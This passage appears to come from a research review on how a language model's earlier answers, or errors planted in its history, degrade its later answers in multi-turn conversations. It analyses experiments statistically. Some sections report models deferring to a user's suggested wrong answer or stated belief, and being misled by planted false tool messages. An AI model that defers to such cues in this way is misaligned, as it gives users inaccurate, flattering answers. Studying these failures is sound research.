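The assistant-omitted answer avoided the error by not naming the authors, so it doesn't show that the model would have named the right ones. As with shorter answers, making fewer claims lowers the number of errors even if the share of false claims stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model summarises 100 papers under each condition. With the history, it names authors for 80 papers and gets 20 wrong. Without the history, it names authors for 20 and gets 5 wrong. Errors fall from 20 to 5, but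 a quarter of the attributions are wrong in both conditions.

Leaving out the names could still be an improvement if the model mainly omitted names it would have gotten wrong. An experimenter can check this by recording whether each fact was right, wrong or not stated, and by asking "Who wrote this paper?" at the end of both conversations so that the model has to give an answer.

Searching only for repeated claims would miss some carried-over errors. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B told a user that a token's probability is proportional to exp(θ × score) and called θ the temperature. The usual formula divides the score by the temperature, so θ was the inverse of the temperature. When the user asked how temperature affects the variety of a model's answers, DeepSeek reused its formula and replied that a low temperature spreads the probabilities out. That follows from the formula as DeepSeek had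 defined it, but a low temperature actually concentrates them. The earlier answer contained the mistaken definition but not this claim. Without that answer in the history, the model explained temperature correctly.

### How common they are

To estimate how often earlier answers harm later ones, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 729 answers by GPT-5.2 in 150 WildChat conversations. It flagged 104 answers (14.3%) as harmed. Of the 150 conversations, 59 (39.3%) contained at least one flagged answer.

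| Type of problem | Flagged answers |
|---|---|
| Following an earlier answer instead of the user's new instruction | 39 |
| Reusing incorrect code, or code in the wrong language | 30 |
| Repeating an invented fact | 27 |
| Repeating a pattern of verbose reasoning | 6 |
| Misusing an earlier formula | 1 |

The published categories add up to 103 answers, one short of the total of 104. The largest category is failure to follow instructions, which doesn't necessarily involve a false statement. Errors in facts and formulas account for 28 of the 729 answers, or 3.8%, and adding code errors brings this to 8%.

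These are also labels that Haiku assigned by reading the whole conversation and judging whether earlier answers had harmed the latest one, which a transcript alone often can't show. Nobody tested the 104 answers individually for a causal effect.

The estimate is sensitive to Haiku's labelling mistakes because most answers are presumably fine. If Haiku catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other answers, the true rate is about 12%. If it wrongly flags 10%, the true rate is about 6%, and two thirds of the flags are false. The researchers reviewed a subset of the flagged answers and confirmed they were genuine. Reviewing some unflagged answers as well would have shown how many cases Haiku missed.

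### Do the errors disappear with filler?

Huang and colleagues next tested whether context length alone could explain the problems. For the 96 flagged answers in the three largest categories, they replaced all the earlier answers with irrelevant text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Haiku flagged none of the new answers, so the researchers concluded that the content of the earlier answers caused the problems.

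Part of the 96 out of 96 result would be expected even if the earlier answers had no influence. The researchers reran only flagged cases, and some errors in a group selected this way will disappear on a second try. Some of the flags may also have been false. Replaying the cases with the original history would have measured both effects together. If, say, Haiku had flagged only 60 of the 96 replayed answers, then 36 of the 96 flags would have disappeared without the filler. Without reruns of unflagged answers, the test also can't show whether the filler caused new errors.

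A bigger problem is that Haiku was asked to flag only errors inherited from an earlier answer. If the earlier answers are Wikipedia passages about other subjects, a false claim about *The Bell Jar* can't have come from them. GPT-5.2 could therefore make the same mistake again, and Haiku would correctly leave it unflagged.

The strength of this evidence therefore depends on which history Haiku saw the second time. Its instructions include the full conversation, but the paper doesn't specify whether that contained the original answers or the filler. If Haiku saw the filler, the result was almost guaranteed. If it saw the original answers, it could have recognised a repeated mistake, so finding none would be much stronger evidence.

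The absence of false alarms suggests that Haiku's input included the filler. A labeller that wrongly flags 5% of clean answers would flag about five of 96 on average, and would have less than a 1% chance of flagging none. Either Haiku's false alarm rate is far below 5%, or the filler made the label nearly impossible to apply. Haiku's reported confidence also rose from about 0.75 on the original flags to about 0.95 on the new verdicts, which again suggests that its input included the filler.

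A better test would begin by writing down the specific mistake in each flagged answer. GPT-5.2 would then answer several times with the original history and several times with filler in its place. A checker who sees no history would look for that mistake in every new answer, without having to guess where it came from.

### Arithmetic problems

Arithmetic problems don't need a labeller, because each has one right answer. Huang and colleagues used 103 of the word problems that Laban and colleagues had split into pieces. Each model answered after every piece, once with its earlier answers in the history and once with placeholders instead. The user's messages contain the whole problem, so omitting the model's answers removes no facts needed to solve it.

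With the full history, accuracy was similar to the multi-turn scores that Laban and colleagues had reported. Removing the earlier answers restored part of the lost accuracy. A test of this size can establish only fairly large effects. For example, if removing the earlier answers made 15 of the 103 final answers newly correct and 7 newly wrong, accuracy would rise by almost 8 percentage points, but the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of about 0.13.

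Three of the published solutions show that earlier answers can lead to a wrong result in different ways. In the first, John has an 80-foot tree, can use 80% of it, cuts that into 4-foot logs, gets five planks from each log and sells the planks for $1.20 apiece. The usable 64 feet make 16 logs and 80 planks, worth $96. Qwen3-4B was first given only the tree's height, so it assumed a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. It based every later step on that volume and answered $97.80. When placeholders replaced its earlier answers, it answered $96.

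The wrong answer came from miscalculated volumes, not from the invented diameter that the researchers blame. The diameter affects the volume of the tree and of each log equally, so it cancels out when the model divides one by the other. With that diameter, the tree's volume should have been 43.6 cubic feet, and the model's volume for each log was also slightly off. Correcting both volumes but keeping the invented diameter would have given $96. An experimenter who edited only the most conspicuous mistake in the history could easily pick the wrong one.

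In the second problem, four students drink 1.5 quarts of tea each, 16 others drink 2 quarts each, and 10 quarts are left, so the party started with 48 quarts, or 12 gallons. When the user had mentioned only the first four students, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 4 gallons. When the user added the other 16, it left out the first group and answered 10.5. With placeholders, it included both groups and got 12. The earlier answer may well have caused this error, but it contained no mistake to carry over, so a corrected history would be identical to the original.

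In the last problem, two pools each lose 4 gallons a minute. Four minutes ago the big pool held twice as much water as the small one, and now it holds four times as much. Qwen3-4B falsely claimed in an earlier answer that equal leaks keep the ratio constant, and it repeated the claim in its final answer. But the final answer was wrong because of a new error. To get the earlier amounts, the model subtracted the 16 gallons each pool had lost instead of adding them, which gave a negative amount of water. Its earlier answer had used the correct equation. The false claim may have caused the new error, but a single pair of answers can't show that.

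### Accuracy with and without the earlier answers

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* gives accuracies for a wider range of tasks, which test its inequality, p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U). The first four rows below are for split-up tasks on which GPT-5-mini had often failed. The fifth covers every database task in the collection. In the last row's tasks, an agent helps customers fix their phone service by running diagnostic tools.

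| Tasks | Model | Number of tasks | Correct with full context | Correct with answers omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems, selected | GPT-5-mini | 20 | 60.0% | 85.0% |
| Python functions, selected | GPT-5-mini | 19 | 15.8% | 73.7% |
| Database queries, selected | GPT-5-mini | 25 | 4.0% | 32.0% |
| Tool calls, selected | GPT-5-mini | 23 | 34.8% | 82.6% |
| Database queries, all | GPT-5.4-mini | 107 | 56.1% | 69.2% |
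| Customer service with tools | GPT-5.4 | 19, three runs each | 68.4% | 0.0% |

The gains in the first four rows are very large, but the researchers chose tasks that the model had got wrong in at least 60% of earlier full-context runs. Some of those failures were probably due to chance. On the word problems, GPT-5-mini was right at most 40% of the time during selection, then scored 60% with the same kind of history.

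The unselected database tasks are a better guide. Omission raised the number solved from 60 to 74. The paper doesn't say how many cases omission rescued and how many it harmed, so the 95% interval for the gain, about 0 to 26 percentage points, treats the two conditions as separate samples. GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.4% of the tasks when it received each one whole, so omission recovered roughly a third of the loss from receiving them in parts. *Contextual Drag* (2026) also reports that filtering wrong drafts out of the context, or training models to disregard them, helped but did not restore the performance of a clean start.

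The customer-service result reverses the inequality. There, the removed messages contained the results of the agent's diagnostic checks, so the agent kept repeating the checks until it ran out of steps. Two other models also failed every task. The inequality therefore holds for tasks in which the user's messages contain everything the model needs, but not for models in general.

The same paper examines whether the harm comes from the earlier answers as a whole or from particular passages. The researchers took 111 passages from the model's earlier answers in 30 conversations and regenerated the final answer repeatedly with and without each passage. Removing a passage raised accuracy by only 2 points on average. The measured effects had a standard deviation of 15.5 points, somewhat more than the 12.5 expected from chance alone. This implies that the real effects had a standard deviation of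 about 9 points, since √(15.5² − 12.5²) ≈ 9.

In 16 cases, removing the passage changed accuracy by at least 25 points, up or down. Chance would produce about nine such cases, so a few passages probably matter a lot, but it's hard to tell which of the 16 they are. The small average effect is consistent with the larger effect of omitting everything, because if a model repeats a mistake in three answers, removing one of them still leaves two copies for it to read.

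### The rival explanation: misread intentions

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* offers a different explanation for the losses on split-up tasks. On this account, models can do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants, because people express themselves in fragments and leave things out. A model may take a new fragment as approval of its last answer when the user meant it as a correction. The paper separates the two abilities as

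p(R | C) = Σ p(R | I) × p(I | C),

where R is the answer, C the conversation so far and I the user's intention, and the sum runs over all possible intentions. The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a request it has understood, and the second is its ability to work out the request from the conversation. The authors argue that the first stays roughly constant and the second deteriorates.

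To test this, they added a "mediator", a model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. A second model then answers this request without seeing the conversation. The mediator also receives guidelines that another model drew up by comparing failed conversations with successful single requests. These are the scores on word problems:

| Model | Task in pieces | Rewritten by the mediator | Whole task at once |
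|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.9 | 77.7 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6 | 80.6 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 78.8 | 86.3 | 94.0 |

The mediator recovered about half of the loss. The gains were largest for tool calls, at 40 points or more for every model. The scoring may explain part of this gain. *Agentic Context Management* points out that this task scores only the last message, and that models may reasonably assume they don't need to repeat earlier calls. A model that receives one complete request has no such reason to omit calls.

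The paper also tests a memory system that stores and retrieves facts from the conversation. It raised GPT-4o-mini's average over four tasks only from 53.6 to 56.5, compared with 73.9 for the mediator. The paper concludes that the model had the facts but failed to infer how the user wanted them applied.

However, the rewritten request replaces the whole conversation, including the model's earlier answers. Under one of the sample guidelines, the mediator must use only information from the user and ignore the AI's responses. The mediator's gain could therefore come from a clearer request, from the missing answers, or from both. The authors did not run the assistant-omitted condition, which would have helped separate these two explanations.

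Their formula also assumes that once the model has identified the intention, the rest of the conversation doesn't affect the answer. That fits the tea problem, where GPT-5.2 apparently treated the 16 students as replacing the first four, but not the plank problem. There, Qwen3-4B correctly identified that John wanted to know his earnings, but made an error because it reused a wrong number.

The two explanations can both be true, because earlier answers may lead a model to misread the user. In *Agentic Context Management*, a separate model reads the conversation and writes a description of the task, which is added to the answering model's context. In single trials on the selected tasks, accuracy on word problems was 80% when the separate model saw only the user's messages and 40% when it also saw the assistant's. On Python functions, accuracy fell from 53% to 11%. The answering model had the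 full history in both cases, so the difference came from the description.

The paper's results on all 107 database tasks allow a rough division of the loss. Omitting the earlier answers raised accuracy by 13 points. Accuracy rose another 6.5 points, to 75.7%, when the researchers replaced the conversation with a description drawn from the user's messages, plus any earlier work that the separate model judged correct. That was still almost 19 points below the score for whole tasks. So removing the answers helped, and restating the request probably helped further, but neither change recovered most of the loss. This division is approximate because the second condition also restored some earlier work and the effects might differ if the changes were made in another order.

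Restating the request while leaving the earlier answers in place would test the intent explanation more directly. Laban and colleagues came close to this with RECAP, where the last message contained the complete request, and GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than in CONCAT. Misread fragments can't explain that gap unless the model also misread the complete request.

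## Planting errors in the history

Removing an earlier answer shows whether the model needed it to make a later mistake. The opposite experiment keeps the earlier answers but makes some of them wrong. In the concert conversation, an experimenter could start from a session in which the model correctly counted 216 seats, change this to 206, and see whether the model gets the profit wrong more often. If it does, the planted error is enough to cause mistakes, though the model may also make them for other reasons.

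Planting errors avoids many of the difficulties of removing earlier answers, because changing "216 seats" to "206 seats" doesn't change the length, format or layout of the conversation. The experimenter can also vary the number of errors and check whether more errors make later answers worse. However, the model didn't make the planted errors itself, so the result may not apply to mistakes it does make.

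### A running total

Sinha and colleagues chose their running-total task because it is so simple that neither missing knowledge nor bad planning could explain a failure. The list has 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user supplies a word, and the model replies with the new total and nothing else. In their sample prompt, "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64. Here are three turns, with two ways of planting an error in the second:

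| Word | Value | Correct totals | Wrong total, and the next builds on it | Wrong total, then back to the true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| coach | −31 | 57 | 60 | 60 |
| doubt | −64 | −7 | −4 | −7 |

Sinha and colleagues score only the latest step. If the history gives 60 after the second turn and the model then answers −4, they count that as right because 60 − 64 = −4, even though the true total is −7. The fourth column has two wrong totals but only one wrong step. The last column has one wrong total but two wrong steps, since going from 60 to −7 subtracts 67 instead of 64. An "error rate of 50%" can describe different histories, depending on whether the experimenter counts wrong totals or wrong steps.

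Steps need to be scored individually because a long calculation will eventually go wrong even if no error influences another. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is p^t. At p = 0.99, this drops below one half after 69 steps. Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven smaller models in the main test, fell below one half within 15 turns. That could happen without earlier errors causing later ones, but the accuracy of single steps would then have stayed level, and it declined as the conversation went on.

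To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with computer-written ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Let e(1) be the error rate in the first turn and e(100, q) the error rate at turn 100 when a share q of the earlier answers is wrong. Then

e(100, q) − e(1) = [e(100, 0) − e(1)] + [e(100, q) − e(100, 0)].

The first bracket is the effect of a long but error-free history, and the second is the effect of the errors. If a model made errors 2% of the time in the first turn, 12% at turn 100 after an error-free history and 40% after a history with many errors, length would account for 10 points of the increase and errors for 28. (These numbers are invented.)

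In the experiment, both brackets were positive for the smaller models. Even with an error-free history, they were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. This loss was smaller in larger models, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a large Qwen3) were almost perfectly accurate. But when the researchers raised the share of planted errors, accuracy fell in the largest models too. They ran these models only 20 to 50 times, and with 20 runs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The steady decline across several error rates and models is therefore stronger evidence than any single measurement.

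In the second bracket, losing 99 correct examples of the task may hurt the model as much as gaining bad ones, because the right answers may themselves help, as with any corrected history. The scoring excludes inherited mistakes, so the extra errors are new ones, such as looking up the wrong number or adding incorrectly.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tests whether a model carries forward an error planted in its history. A model kept a counter for 200 steps. At one point after step 100, the experimenters added 10 to the counter in the model's latest line before it entered the history. In all 20 runs, the model carried the extra 10 forward and never corrected it. When it also received an exact reminder from outside, it returned to the right count within two steps every time. The result is clear but unsurprising, because the model had instructions to carry the previous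 value forward. Sinha and colleagues' scoring rule would count the steps after the planted error as correct, as long as the model kept counting properly.

### Thinking before answering

Some models write out reasoning before each answer, which developers train them to do by rewarding correct results. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3 models with this "thinking" switched on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was a planted error. The researchers suggest two reasons. Training on rewards may make a model less likely to continue whatever text it is given, and the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh at each turn.

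Telling an ordinary model to think step by step did not have the same effect. The Gemma3 models stopped reasoning after a few turns if their earlier reasoning was missing from the history, so the researchers had to leave it in. If they had then changed only the final number in an earlier answer, it would have contradicted the reasoning above it, and the experiment would have tested how the model handles contradictions. The researchers therefore had a program write flawed reasoning as well, and accuracy still fell as errors increased. The Qwen3 models differed from the Gemma3 models in their training and also couldn't read their old reasoning. Leaving that reasoning in the Qwen3 models' history would help show which difference matters.

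Sinha and colleagues read the Qwen3 models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers, which is hard to reconcile with the scoring. A model that ignored those answers would have to add up all the numbers again and would arrive at the true total. If the last planted total was wrong, the true total doesn't follow from it and should count as an error under the rule for single steps. Either the researchers also accepted true totals in this test, or the models used the last total without mentioning it. In the second case, the models carried the planted error forward and only avoided making new ones.

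Laban and colleagues tested two reasoning models, and both did worse when the user revealed the task in pieces. This is compatible with the Qwen3 result because the tasks differ. In the running-total task, each turn gives the model everything it needs for a correct answer. In the split-up tasks, a model may write a page of code before the user has fully specified what the code must do. A reasoning model can easily recompute a sum from a list of words, but discarding half a program and starting again is harder.

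### A wrong answer to the same question

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers to the same question the model then had to answer. The user asks a question, the assistant replies with a wrong answer in bold and no working, and the user repeats the question word for word. In the main version for math, this happens twice before the model gives its own answer. The planted answer was usually the tested model's most common mistake. In a second version, the user asks the question once and adds "I think the correct answer is", followed by the wrong number.

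The researchers used ten models. They tested three commercial ones on 43 problems about how shapes intersect and fit together, and collected 50 answers to each problem in each condition. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No planted error | Two wrong answers from the assistant | One wrong suggestion from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 |
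| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 |

The paper summarises these results as falls in accuracy of 37% when the assistant was wrong and 39% when the user was. Both figures are averages of relative falls. In percentage points, the average falls are 20 and 22. The effect varied widely between models. When the assistant was wrong, GPT-4.1 lost 64% of its accuracy and Claude lost only 6%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro thinks before it answers, but its score still fell 27 points when the history contained wrong answers from the assistant. So thinking doesn't protect every model on every task. However, Nam and colleagues limited Gemini to 2,048 tokens of thinking, while Sinha and colleagues gave the Qwen3 models up to 32,000 per turn.

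The prompt is unusual because people rarely ask an identical question three times without commenting on the replies. A model might take the repetition as a hint that its answer was wrong and become more likely to change it, so the test would underestimate the harm. The bare answers could also lead the model to answer without reasoning first. Sinha and colleagues saw models stop reasoning when the history contained no reasoning, and this could lower accuracy here even if the model ignored the planted number. Planting correct, equally bare answers to *other* questions would show how much the format matters. The format can't be the whole explanation, because the user's suggestion did about as much damage with no earlier answers to imitate.

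Multiple-choice questions show more directly whether models copy. Nam and colleagues tested seven small open models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and planted one of the three wrong options at random. If the planted option had no influence, a wrong answer would match it one time in three, even for a model that favours one wrong option, because the planted option is random. After two planted answers, the share of wrong answers that matched ranged from 45% for Gemma-2-2B to 87% for Qwen3-4B. After ten, it ranged from 75% to 99%.

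Accuracy on these questions supports the same conclusion. Five planted answers reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 41% to 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The model should not have done worse than chance if the strange conversation had only confused it.

Models copied correct answers too. In a programming test, the researchers planted working solutions that used unusual methods, such as a table listing every possible input. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had never used these methods on its own, but after seeing one five times in the history, it used that method in all 50 attempts on three of the five problems. Copying is therefore harmful only when the earlier answer is wrong or the user wants something new.

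To measure the effect of repetition, Nam and colleagues gave three of the small models between one and five copies of the same wrong answer. These are average percentages of correct answers over six multiple-choice tests:

| Model | No error | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 5 copies | User's suggestion, once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 41.4 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2 | 24.2 | 21.8 | 18.8 | 15.7 | 21.2 |
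| Qwen3-4B | 65.1 | 58.8 | 55.4 | 52.3 | 49.3 | 50.0 |

Each further copy lowered accuracy, but the first caused 40% to 67% of the total drop from all five. These averages combine tests with very different results. With five copies, Qwen3-4B lost 2 points on ARC, a set of school science questions, but 32 on a test about people's motives. On the motives test, the model had only 16 tokens for its answer, so it could not reason in writing. Room to reason is not enough to prevent large losses, though, since the model had 2,048 tokons on GPQA and still lost 26 points.

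### The assistant's errors and the user's

Chat models learn to treat the roles in a conversation differently, so the same wrong statement may have more influence in one role than in another. Nam and colleagues tested this by asking models to answer yes or no to 56 controversial claims, such as that employers should be allowed to monitor employees with tracking tools. Without any planted text, the three commercial models gave their less common answer less than 5% of the time. They switched to it in 28% of their answers when the history showed the assistant taking that side, and in 18% when the user claimed to "strongly believe" it.

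Nam and colleagues conclude that models can defer more to views attributed to them than to the user's views. Repetition may explain this difference, because the assistant's view appeared twice in the history and the user's only once, and their other results show that repeating a planted answer makes it more influential. For GPT-4.1, the two figures were almost equal, at 21% and 20%.

Comparing one wrong answer from the user with one from the assistant is fairer, and in that comparison the user had more influence. In the table of multiple-choice results, all three models did worse after the user's suggestion than after the assistant's answer. The wording still differed, since the user offered an opinion about the answer while the assistant simply gave an answer, and only the assistant's version repeated the question.

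Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, found the reverse on math problems. They gave Qwen3-8B 103 complete problems, ten times each, and planted a wrong number that was usually the right answer plus one. In the first version, an assistant message after the problem stated that the assistant had already solved it and that its "checked calculation" gave this number. The user then asked for the final answer. Accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%. In the second version, the user's message included a hint "from a previous verified calculation" with the same number, and accuracy fell to 63.1%.

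Lin and colleagues warn that this is not a fair test of which role the model relies on more. In the assistant's version, the problem appears to be finished, and the user's last message asks only for "the final answer to the original problem now", so a model that repeats the number may just be following that request. In the user's version, the problem is still unsolved, so the model is more likely to work it out. Asking the model to solve the problem again in both versions would remove this difference.

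A test of authorship alone would compare two conversations that differ only in whether the user or the assistant states the error. Before the question about the concert's profit, for example, the user could write "The hall has 206 seats" and the assistant "Acknowledged", or the user could write "Acknowledged" and the assistant "The hall has 206 seats". Everything else would stay the same, including the number of times the error appears. None of the comparisons above is this tightly controlled, and their results conflict, so it remains unclear whether models are more easily misled by their own statements or by users' statements.

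False statements can also come from software. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent just after it wrote to a database, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They varied the message about whether the write had worked, and separately restored the database to its state before or after the write.

| State of the database | Tasks completed after a "success" message | Tasks completed after a "failure" message |
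|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | 28% (message false) | 45% (message true) |
| The change is present | 49% (message true) | 38% (message false) |

The false message did harm in both rows, so even recent models that can check the database are vulnerable to a planted false message. However, the messages also differed in ways other than truth. A success message sometimes included useful details, such as the identifier of a sent email, and only the failure message explicitly stated that no data had changed.

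### How planted errors differ from natural ones

An experimenter can plant a wrong answer in every conversation, but a model makes its own mistakes in only some conversations, and mostly on questions that are hard for it. In the earlier example, half the questions are easy, with a 10% error rate, and half are hard, with a 70% error rate. Suppose a wrong earlier answer raises these rates to 55% and 85%, while a right one changes nothing.

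| Conversations | Average rise in the error rate |
|---|---|
| All, with a wrong answer planted in each | 30 points |
| Those in which the model itself made the earlier error | about 19 points |
| All, with the model's own earlier answers | 7.5 points |

The middle figure is lower than the first because most natural errors occur on hard questions, which the model would often get wrong anyway. The last is lower still because the earlier answer was right in 60% of conversations. All three figures reflect the same influence of one wrong answer on the next, so planted errors can have a large effect even if the effect in ordinary use is small.

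Planting can only add errors on questions that the model would otherwise get right. Nam and colleagues report that initial competence does little to protect a model, because accuracy before and after planting was only weakly correlated across questions. This held for GPT-4.1 (a correlation of 0.13) and for most of the small models after many repetitions. The correlation was higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73), which mainly kept their strengths and weaknesses.

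Planted errors may also be less convincing than natural ones. A model's own mistake is an answer that was plausible to the model, and it often comes with an argument. A randomly chosen option lacks that plausibility and has no argument behind it, although the GPQA results show that models copy such options anyway. To get closer to natural mistakes, an experimenter can have the model answer the earlier question many times, then plant one of its wrong answers in one condition and one of its right answers in the other. Nam and colleagues did part of this by planting each model's most common wrong answer in the math problems, but they left out the usual explanation.

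Training experiments suggest that the difference between planted errors and a model's own errors matters. Nam and colleagues rewarded three small models for right answers to questions whose history contained a planted mistake, and compared them with models that had received the same training without the mistakes. On a test of social common sense with three planted errors, training with mistakes raised scores by 16 points more than the comparison training for Gemma-2-2B and 8 points more for Qwen3-4B. When the models instead made three attempts in a row and could read their own earlier ones, the extra gain was only 1 point for Gemma and 2 for Qwen. On GPQA, however, Gemma's extra gain in the same kind of test was 8 points.

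*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes another attempt, in which researchers trained models on worked solutions. A fifth of the solutions contained one to four planted mistakes, each followed by an exclamation ("AH!") and the correct step. Although the researchers modelled the planted mistakes on those the models tended to make, the training did not teach the models to correct themselves.

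Training on natural errors carried over to planted errors better than the reverse. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own conversations about math problems split across several messages, including its own mistakes. For each word of its final answer, they adjusted the model towards the predictions of an unchanged copy that had read the whole problem in one message. Accuracy on split-up problems rose from 65.9% to 82.5%. The trained model also resisted the planted errors, scoring 89.3% with the assistant's wrong solution and 88.3% with the user's wrong hint. It still scored 82.5% on an altered version of the task that required information from an earlier assistant message, so it had not simply learned to ignore everything the assistant had written.

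Lin and colleagues also tested the influence of natural errors directly. They took 537 cases from split-up problems in which Qwen3-8B had committed itself to a wrong answer before it had all the facts. In each case they measured

margin = log p(right answer) − log p(its own earlier wrong answer)

at the point where the model was about to give its final answer, averaging over tokens so that long answers were not at a disadvantage. In 324 cases the margin was zero or negative, meaning that the model considered its old answer at least as likely as the right one. Hiding the passages that stated the old answer raised the margin by 0.86 in these cases and by less than 0.01 in the other 213. For an answer of one token, a rise of 0.86 makes the right answer 2.4 times as likely relative to the wrong one.

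Because the researchers sorted the cases by their margin, regression to the mean exaggerates this contrast. But the average margin over all 537 cases rose by 0.52, and random shifts would have left it unchanged. So hiding the model's own mistakes made the right answer more likely, and planted mistakes also mislead this model. The margin measures the model's preference between two particular answers, so it doesn't show how many final answers would have changed from wrong to right.

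## Editing recorded conversations and replaying them

Li and colleagues ran the widest test so far of whether models do better without their own earlier answers. They used all six tasks that Laban and colleagues had split into pieces, whereas Huang and colleagues had used only the math problems from that collection. The five models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B.

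Each model first had an ordinary SHARDED conversation, in which a simulated user revealed the task bit by bit. Li and colleagues then kept the user's messages word for word, replaced every earlier answer with "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the final answer again. They scored each final answer from 0 to 1.

### Replacing every earlier answer

Replacing the models' earlier answers raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577 over 2,973 pairs, a gain of 0.027 with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.041. About 5% of the planned pairs are missing because one of the scores or recordings was unusable. The five models scored 0.186 lower on average in SHARDED, where the task arrives in pieces, than in FULL, where they get the whole task at once, so replacing their earlier answers recovered about a seventh of the loss.

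The effect also differed greatly between tasks and models:

| Conversations | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.027 | 0.013 to 0.041 |
| Tool calls | +0.223 | 0.181 to 0.265 |
| Database queries | +0.036 | −0.007 to 0.080 |
| Python functions | −0.133 | −0.180 to −0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, all tasks | −0.149 | −0.186 to −0.111 |

The other three tasks changed less than database queries did. Since all six tasks have equal weight in the overall average, the average for the five tasks other than tool calls is

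(6 × 0.027 − 0.223) / 5 ≈ −0.012.

So the positive result depends on tool calls, and part of that gain may come from how they are scored. *Agentic Context Management* criticises the scoring rule for counting only the calls in the final message. If a user asks for the weather in Paris and later adds Rome, a model that can see its earlier call for Paris may write only the one for Rome. If "Acknowledged" has replaced the first call, the model is more likely to write both. The earlier answer influences the final one here, but it contains no mistake, and it is debatable whether the final answer is an error. Scoring all the calls across the conversation would show how much of the gain remains.

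When placeholders replaced the models' earlier answers, four of the five improved by about 0.07 on average, but DeepSeek lost 0.149, on top of the 0.211 it had already lost between FULL and SHARDED. On balance, its earlier answers seem to have helped it, so its trouble with SHARDED conversations must come from something else. Alternatively, DeepSeek may perform worse after a series of one-word replies under its name. Repeating the test with a different placeholder would help to distinguish between these explanations.

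### Rescued and harmed answers

Four of the tasks have answers that are simply right or wrong. Here are the results for those 1,924 pairs:

| | Right with placeholders | Wrong with placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the earlier answers | 1,134 both right | 195 harmed |
| Wrong with the earlier answers | 303 rescued | 292 both wrong |

The net gain is (303 − 195) / 1,924, or 5.6 percentage points. Li and colleagues also report that placeholders rescued 50.9% of the 595 failures and harmed 14.7% of the 1,329 successes. These two percentages aren't comparable, so they don't show that removing earlier answers is more than three times as likely to help as to harm.

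Some answers could switch between right and wrong even if the models answered again with nothing changed. If a model has a probability e of getting a question wrong, the chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one is e(1 − e), the same as the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one, so about as many answers would switch in each direction. If 150 switched each way, they would make up 25% of the failures but only 11% of the successes, because there were fewer failures to begin with. Without an unedited replay, we can't tell how much of each percentage comes from such switching.

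The net gain is more trustworthy than either percentage because chance switches cancel out on average. This assumes that the recorded answer was an ordinary sample from the model, which may not be true. In the original experiment by Laban and colleagues, a conversation ended as soon as the model gave a right answer. Li and colleagues don't say whether they kept this rule. If they did, the recorded answers had an advantage. For example, if a model offers a complete solution in each of the last two turns, with a 50% chance of being right each time, the recorded conversation will end in success 75% of the time, but a single new answer will be right only 50% of the time. Replacing the earlier answers would then appear to lower the success rate by 25 percentage points even if it had no effect.

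This could explain some of the loss on Python functions, since a model can offer a complete function after every message. The limit of 1,000 tokens per answer might also have cut off more answers in one condition than in the other. But the loss may well be real, because a model that can't see its earlier draft has to write the whole function again, even when the draft contains working code that needs only a small change.

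### Comparisons with a fresh baseline

An unedited replay removes the advantage of the recorded answer, because both conditions then get one new answer. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, generated both answers afresh in this way. They replayed recorded conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, once with its earlier answers and once with those answers deleted. These are the percentages of correct answers:

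| Task | With the earlier answers | Without them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 16.8 | 54.5 | +37.7 |
| Word problems | 60.2 | 78.0 | +17.8 |
| Python functions | 74.4 | 79.9 | +5.5 |
| Database queries | 38.2 | 43.2 | +5.0 |

As in the larger experiment, tool calls gained far more than database queries. The result for Python functions went in the opposite direction from that experiment, but the gain was only nine more correct answers out of 164, and Zheng and colleagues give p-values for the other three tasks but not for this one. Still, it suggests that removing earlier code does not harm every model.

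Scores on word problems also improved much more than in the experiment by Li and colleagues, where the change was smaller than the 0.036 for database queries. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, which also generated fresh answers in both conditions, found large gains on the same kind of problem. Removing the models' earlier replies raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 69% to 90% and Mistral-7B's from 6% to 35%. Llama-4 Scout's rose from 85% to 96%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

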